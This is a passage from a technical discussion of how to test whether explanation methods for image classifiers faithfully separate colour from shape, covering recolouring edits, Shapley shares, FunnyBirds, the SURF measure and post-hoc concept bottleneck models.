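| Crest flattened | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Wing from dull red to brown | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Bill from orange-red to grey | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The average error is about 0.7 points. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two columns have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, is 0.4. Doubling every value in the map would not change the rank correlation, which is why the average error is also useful. The map is clearly wrong about the wing, and the next step might be to recolour the breast to check whether the evidence came from there.

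Deleting pixels can't replace this test, because it can check a map's total for each part but not how the map divides that total among factors. Covering the head, for example, removes all four factors together. The head's four cells add up to 5.0, so the map predicts a fall of 5.0. A map that assigned all 5.0 points to colour, or all of them to the crest, would predict the same fall.

Some explanations predict those totals well. Tomczyk and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between the predicted and actual effects of removing one of their isolated parts, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods. This doesn't test the individual cells, and neither does covering parts of CUB birds or swapping parts between species.

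### Recolouring tests

The hue test of LucidPPN isolates colour but changes it across the whole picture. A test of one cell needs a local change, and Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, come closer to this. Their model replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with a set of concept vectors. Each patch of the image receives a weight for each concept, and the score of a species is a sum over the concepts:

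species score = sum of (average weight of the concept) × (effect of the concept on the species)

The CUB experiment used 95 attributes tied to a location on the bird, such as leg colour, and 13 that describe the whole bird, such as size and main colour. With a large vision transformer, the model identified 90.3% of the birds, compared with 87.7% for the transformer alone.

In one example, the researchers coloured the body of a painted bunting black. The model then predicted grey as the bird's main colour, changed its predictions for several other attributes, and classified the bird as a gray catbird, a dark grey species. Colour evidently influenced the decision, but this is a single picture and the researchers did not predict the size of the effect. The grey prediction is also odd, because the bird was black. The model may have inferred the colour from a resemblance to a catbird instead of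 measuring it directly. Using a colour that no bird of that shape has would help to distinguish these two explanations, since an attribute that measures colour should change to match the paint.

The scores that Hong and colleagues display wouldn't be enough for a numerical prediction either. For a Brandt's cormorant, black legs score 0.66 and grey legs 0.31, but these are only the weights in the formula. An attribute with a large weight contributes little if its effect on the species is small, so a prediction for recoloured legs would have to use the product of weight and effect.

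They also added and removed concepts in order of importance, and accuracy changed faster than with a random order. But a random order is a weak baseline, and the models in this test had 20 unlabelled concepts, so the test doesn't show whether the named colours and shapes are faithful.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in words. Its procedure edits the things an explanation mentions, then checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. One edit turns a pedestrian on a kerb into a red fire hydrant. This is a reasonable way to test whether the pedestrian mattered, but it changes colour, shape and texture together. The same procedure could test colour as a factor if the edit changed only the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

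### When colour and shape interact

The predictions so far assume that the effects of the factors add. Suppose instead that the score is the product of a colour value and a shape value, as it is at each location in LucidPPN. If colour is 0.9 and shape is 0.8, the score is 0.72. Suppose also that removing a factor lowers its value to a baseline of 0.1.

- Removing colour leaves 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, a fall of 0.64.
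- Removing shape leaves 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a fall of 0.63.
- Removing both leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a fall of 0.71.

The separate falls add up to 1.27, more than the whole score of 0.72. Each fall includes most of the same evidence, because colour and shape each add little to the score here without the other.

Shapley values, which MorphoSHAP uses for regions, split the fall of 0.71 between the factors by averaging each factor's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing colour first lowers the score by 0.64. Removing it after shape lowers the score by only 0.08, from 0.09 to 0.01. For shape, the corresponding falls are 0.63 and 0.07.

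colour's share = (0.64 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.36

shape's share = (0.63 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.71, but neither share is the effect of a single edit. If someone greys out the bird, the score falls by 0.64, and a reader who expected a fall of 0.36 would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed. Researchers therefore have to use the edits to compute the same kind of quantity that the explanation reports. To test Shapley shares for two factors, they need to measure the score with both factors, with each one alone and with neither.

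The shares also don't show how the factors combine. Suppose a second network uses the larger value, so either colour or shape is enough. Its score for the same bird is 0.9.

| | Colour × shape | Larger of colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Fall without colour | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Fall without shape | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Fall without both | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Colour's Shapley share | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Shape's Shapley share | 0.35 | 0.35 |

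Shape has a share of 0.35 in both networks. Removing it eliminates nearly all of the first network's score, but removing it alone has no effect on the second's. A test that changed only one factor at a time would miss shape's role in the second network.

A clearer explanation would list the interaction separately. In the first network, restoring colour alone to the baseline picture adds 0.08 and restoring shape alone adds 0.07. The remaining 0.56 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them by convention.

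Changing the baseline from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the shares in the first network to 0.26 for colour and 0.21 for shape, so an explanation should specify what replaces the red. A complete test would also require 4,096 versions of the photograph, one for each combination of present and missing attributes in the twelve cells of the cardinal's table.

### Unfamiliar images

As with shuffled tiles, turning a cardinal's head grey could lower its score simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Changes inside the network have the same problem. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) raises two objections to tests that delete concepts. First, setting a concept to zero, or its pixels to grey, may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. Second, the altered input may be so unlike normal data that the network's output means little. The paper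 cites earlier work in which researchers manipulated a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide its dependence on a feature that it still used on ordinary inputs.

These objections weaken the evidence from many of the deletion tests in earlier sections, including those that switched off channels or removed named directions, but they don't make it worthless. If deleting the concepts that a method ranks highest does far more damage than deleting others in the same way, the strangeness of the resulting inputs is unlikely to be the only explanation, unless one deletion produces stranger inputs than the other.

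A sham edit can make this comparison more precise for colour. The researcher repaints the cardinal's head in another red that is common among cardinals, with the same software and outline. If this lowers the score by 0.8 and painting the head brown lowers it by 3.0, about 2.2 points are due to the change from red to brown, assuming both edits leave similar marks. Using several kinds of replacement also helps. Tomczyk and colleagues tested removal with an average colour, a blurred copy and noise.

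Another remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content. An image generator can do this, but one that has learned that cardinals are red may restore the red, or alter the mask along with the colour. Kumar and Ahuja note that averaging over many plausible replacements would be more accurate than using a single one, but takes a lot of computation. For the head colour, this would mean averaging the score over the colours such a head could have instead of choosing brown or grey.

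Researchers can also include altered images in the training data, so that the test images resemble those used in training. But this produces a new network, which may rely on different evidence from the original. For example, if half of the cardinals in the training images had grey heads, red would be less useful for identifying cardinals, and the new network would probably rely on it less.

### FunnyBirds

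Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used this approach for artificial birds in *FunnyBirds*. They drew 50 invented species from 3D models with five removable parts. The 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings allow 2,592 combinations, and each species is one of these. For half of the 50,000 training pictures, the researchers randomly removed up to five parts and counted every species with the remaining parts as a correct answer, so a bird without a beak was an ordinary input.

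The researchers tested an explanation by removing one part at a time and calculating the rank correlation between the parts' relevance and the resulting falls in the score. They report the result on a scale where 0.5 means no relation. The table shows the results converted back to ordinary correlations for three methods, including RISE, which hides random areas of the picture and records how the score changes.

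| Explanation | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

All three methods were poor at ranking the parts of a ResNet-50 by importance, although the network classified every test picture correctly. They were much better at identifying which parts mattered at all. A method's result for one network also does not reliably predict its result for another, even on the same pictures.

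BagNet, which classifies small patches separately, reached a correlation of 0.52 with its built-in explanation. ProtoPNet had a correlation of −0.52, so parts with high relevance tended to matter less. This may be partly due to how Hesse and colleagues converted its prototypes into relevance values for parts, which involved adding up scores over rectangular boxes. But ProtoPNet also matched patches to prototypes poorly. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same part as the prototype they were supposed to resemble, and 263 touched no part of the bird.

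Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the network as if it processed each part separately. If two parts interact, as colour and shape did in the first example, removing them one at a time counts their joint evidence twice.

FunnyBirds mainly tests parts. The designs of a part differ in shape, colour or both, so replacing one wing with another may change both factors at once. The researchers also tried textured parts but left them out because the networks learned to ignore the texture and the results hardly changed.

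### Testing explanations without changing the image

Kumar and Ahuja test whether someone could work out the network's scores from the explanation alone. Their measure, SURF, uses no altered inputs. It applies to explanations whose concepts are found without labels, as directions in the last layer before the scores. To reconstruct a class's score, SURF multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance for that class and adds the products. If "red" has a strength of 0.8 and an importance of 3, and "crest" has a strength of 1 and an importance of 2, the reconstructed score is 4.4.

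SURF then compares, for every class, the reconstructed scores with the network's real scores. One version averages the absolute errors in the raw scores. The other converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the network gives the cardinal a probability of 0.9 and the tanager 0.1, while the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

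Two older measures, from the methods ICE and ConceptSHAP, use the concepts to rebuild the network's activations, then pass these through the rest of the original network to classify the image. Kumar and Ahuja tested all three measures on explanations of known quality, using a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs of objects. They started with a perfect explanation, the weights in the network's last layer, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts as well. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

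| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect wrong ones. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network to rebuild the activations, and it gave the completely random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. These results cast serious doubt on earlier claims of faithfulness based on either measure. But Kumar and Ahuja excluded deletion tests from the comparison, so we don't know whether those would have detected the random explanations.

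They then used SURF to evaluate seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. HU-MCD and MCD represent each concept with several directions instead of one. Another of the methods is a sparse autoencoder, which FaCT also uses as a component.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
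| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Four methods nearly always reproduce the network's choice of class but not its probabilities. Agreement on the top class is a weak test, since the explanation with random importances still agreed with the network 97.5% of the time. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They also question the claim from deletion tests that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD, because MCD did better once both methods had more concepts.

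The results for the last three methods need more cautious interpretation. ConceptSHAP's importances are Shapley shares of a measure based on accuracy, so there is little reason to expect that multiplying them by concept strengths would give a raw score. A large SURF error shows that people can't use the displayed numbers this way, but the concepts may still be related to the network's decision.

A small error doesn't show that a factor explanation is good. The perfect explanation in this test has directions that represent whole classes, which don't reveal whether colour or shape mattered. SURF also covers only the last layer, so it can't show whether the strength of a "red wing" concept comes from the wing.

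### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds named attributes to a trained network. The network stays fixed, a new layer converts its activations into attribute scores, and another layer predicts the class from those scores. The attribute labels often come from a different set of images or from a model such as CLIP, so the target images don't have to be labelled by hand.

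Researchers have often judged such models by how accurately they predict the class. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why this is misleading. Suppose the network has two activations, *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = 1, and the new layer mixes them arbitrarily:

"red" = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ = 4

"crest" = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂ = 5

The names are meaningless, but the next layer can recover the activations as (4 + 2 × 5) / 7 = 2 and (3 × 4 − 5) / 7 = 1, and then classify the image as before. The researchers prove that exact recovery is also possible in a larger network if its activations vary in no more independent directions than there are attribute scores. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, published post-hoc models were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random attributes.

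The attributes themselves were tested on Elements, a dataset of simple drawn objects whose shape, colour and texture are known. The task was to classify each object into one of 36 combinations of attributes, such as a red striped square. The table compares the learned final layer with the correct rule for turning attributes into a class.

| Source of the attribute labels | Attributes correct | Class correct, learned layer | Class correct, true rule |
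|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the learned layer, every model looks almost perfect. With the true rule, the Grounding DINO version does hardly better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. Its 85% score for attributes overstates how well it detects them, because most attributes are absent from any given picture and the detector often missed the ones that were present.

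Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they tended to cancel out in training, but systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the new layer will learn to use water as evidence for "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO did best on this measure (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and they recommend it on that basis. Yet it had by far the worst result with the true rule. The three values are close, and the training methods were not identical, but the measure is clearly not enough for choosing a labelling model.

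Their method for detecting unsuitable training pictures works better. They train a simple classifier to distinguish two sets of pictures by the network's activations, which doesn't require attribute labels for the new pictures. Across their four sets, the more easily the classifier distinguished two sets, the more errors the attribute scores made when transferred from one to the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The same technique could be used to check a sham edit. If a classifier could easily distinguish the repainted red heads from the originals, the edit would probably have left marks that the network can detect.

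### Separate control of colour and shape

Researchers can change colour, shape and texture separately in Elements, but its objects have no labelled parts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found CUB in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and built an alternative dataset with labelled parts, in which researchers decide how the attributes determine the class. It contains 7,680 robots with nine body parts or features, and there are ten kinds of foot and six kinds of hand. A researcher can change the foot without changing the other parts, but can only change colour by choosing one of 71 schemes for the whole robot.

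SUB, a set of artificial bird pictures by Bader and colleagues, includes changes of colour, shape and pattern at named parts, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. These changes are less precise than in a drawing. To change a beak's shape, they asked the image generator for a beak like another species', so the beak's colour could change too. They checked the pictures and kept only 50 of the 500 generated for each combination, but small differences elsewhere on the bird could remain.

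| Dataset | What researchers can change | Obstacle to a separate test at each part |
|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | The design of each part | Two designs may differ in both colour and shape |
| Elements | The shape, colour and texture of an object | The objects have no labelled parts |
| Robots | The shape of each body part | One colour scheme covers the whole robot |
| SUB | A colour, shape or pattern at a part | No matching picture without the change |

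None of the four lets researchers vary colour and shape independently at every part. FunnyBirds would probably be the easiest to extend, because its birds are 3D models and software can recolour a part without changing its shape. Three shapes and three colours for each of the five parts would give 59,049 possible birds. Researchers could change a wing's shape, its colour, or both, and measure directly how the two interact.

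### What artificial images can prove

Even in such a dataset, researchers would know the rule behind the labels but not necessarily the rule the network had learned. If a red wing and a curved bill each identify a species, a network can be perfectly accurate using either one, so an explanation that credits only the bill may be correct. Hesse and colleagues allow for this by accepting any set of parts that is enough to identify the species, and they change the picture to find out which parts the network used.

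Artificial images are most useful for finding methods that don't work. If a method can't distinguish colour from shape when the edits are exact and the altered birds are familiar, there is little reason to trust it on photographs. Some failures appear in both settings. Hesse and colleagues found that ProtoPNet often matched parts that a person would not consider similar, which agrees with the human studies in *HIVE*.

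An explanation method that works on artificial data might not work on a network trained on photographs. In artificial data, colour and shape can vary independently, which encourages a network to represent them separately. In photographs, particular colours and shapes often occur together, and a network may then mix up the evidence from the two, as Raman and colleagues' model did with the parts of birds.

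A better test would train the network on artificial data in which visual factors are strongly correlated. Skirzyński and colleagues let researchers set how often each robot appears, so two shapes could occur together in nearly all of the training pictures and separately in the test pictures. Controlling the colours and shapes of individual parts in the same way would show whether a factor map remains accurate when the network could classify most training pictures without distinguishing colour from shape.
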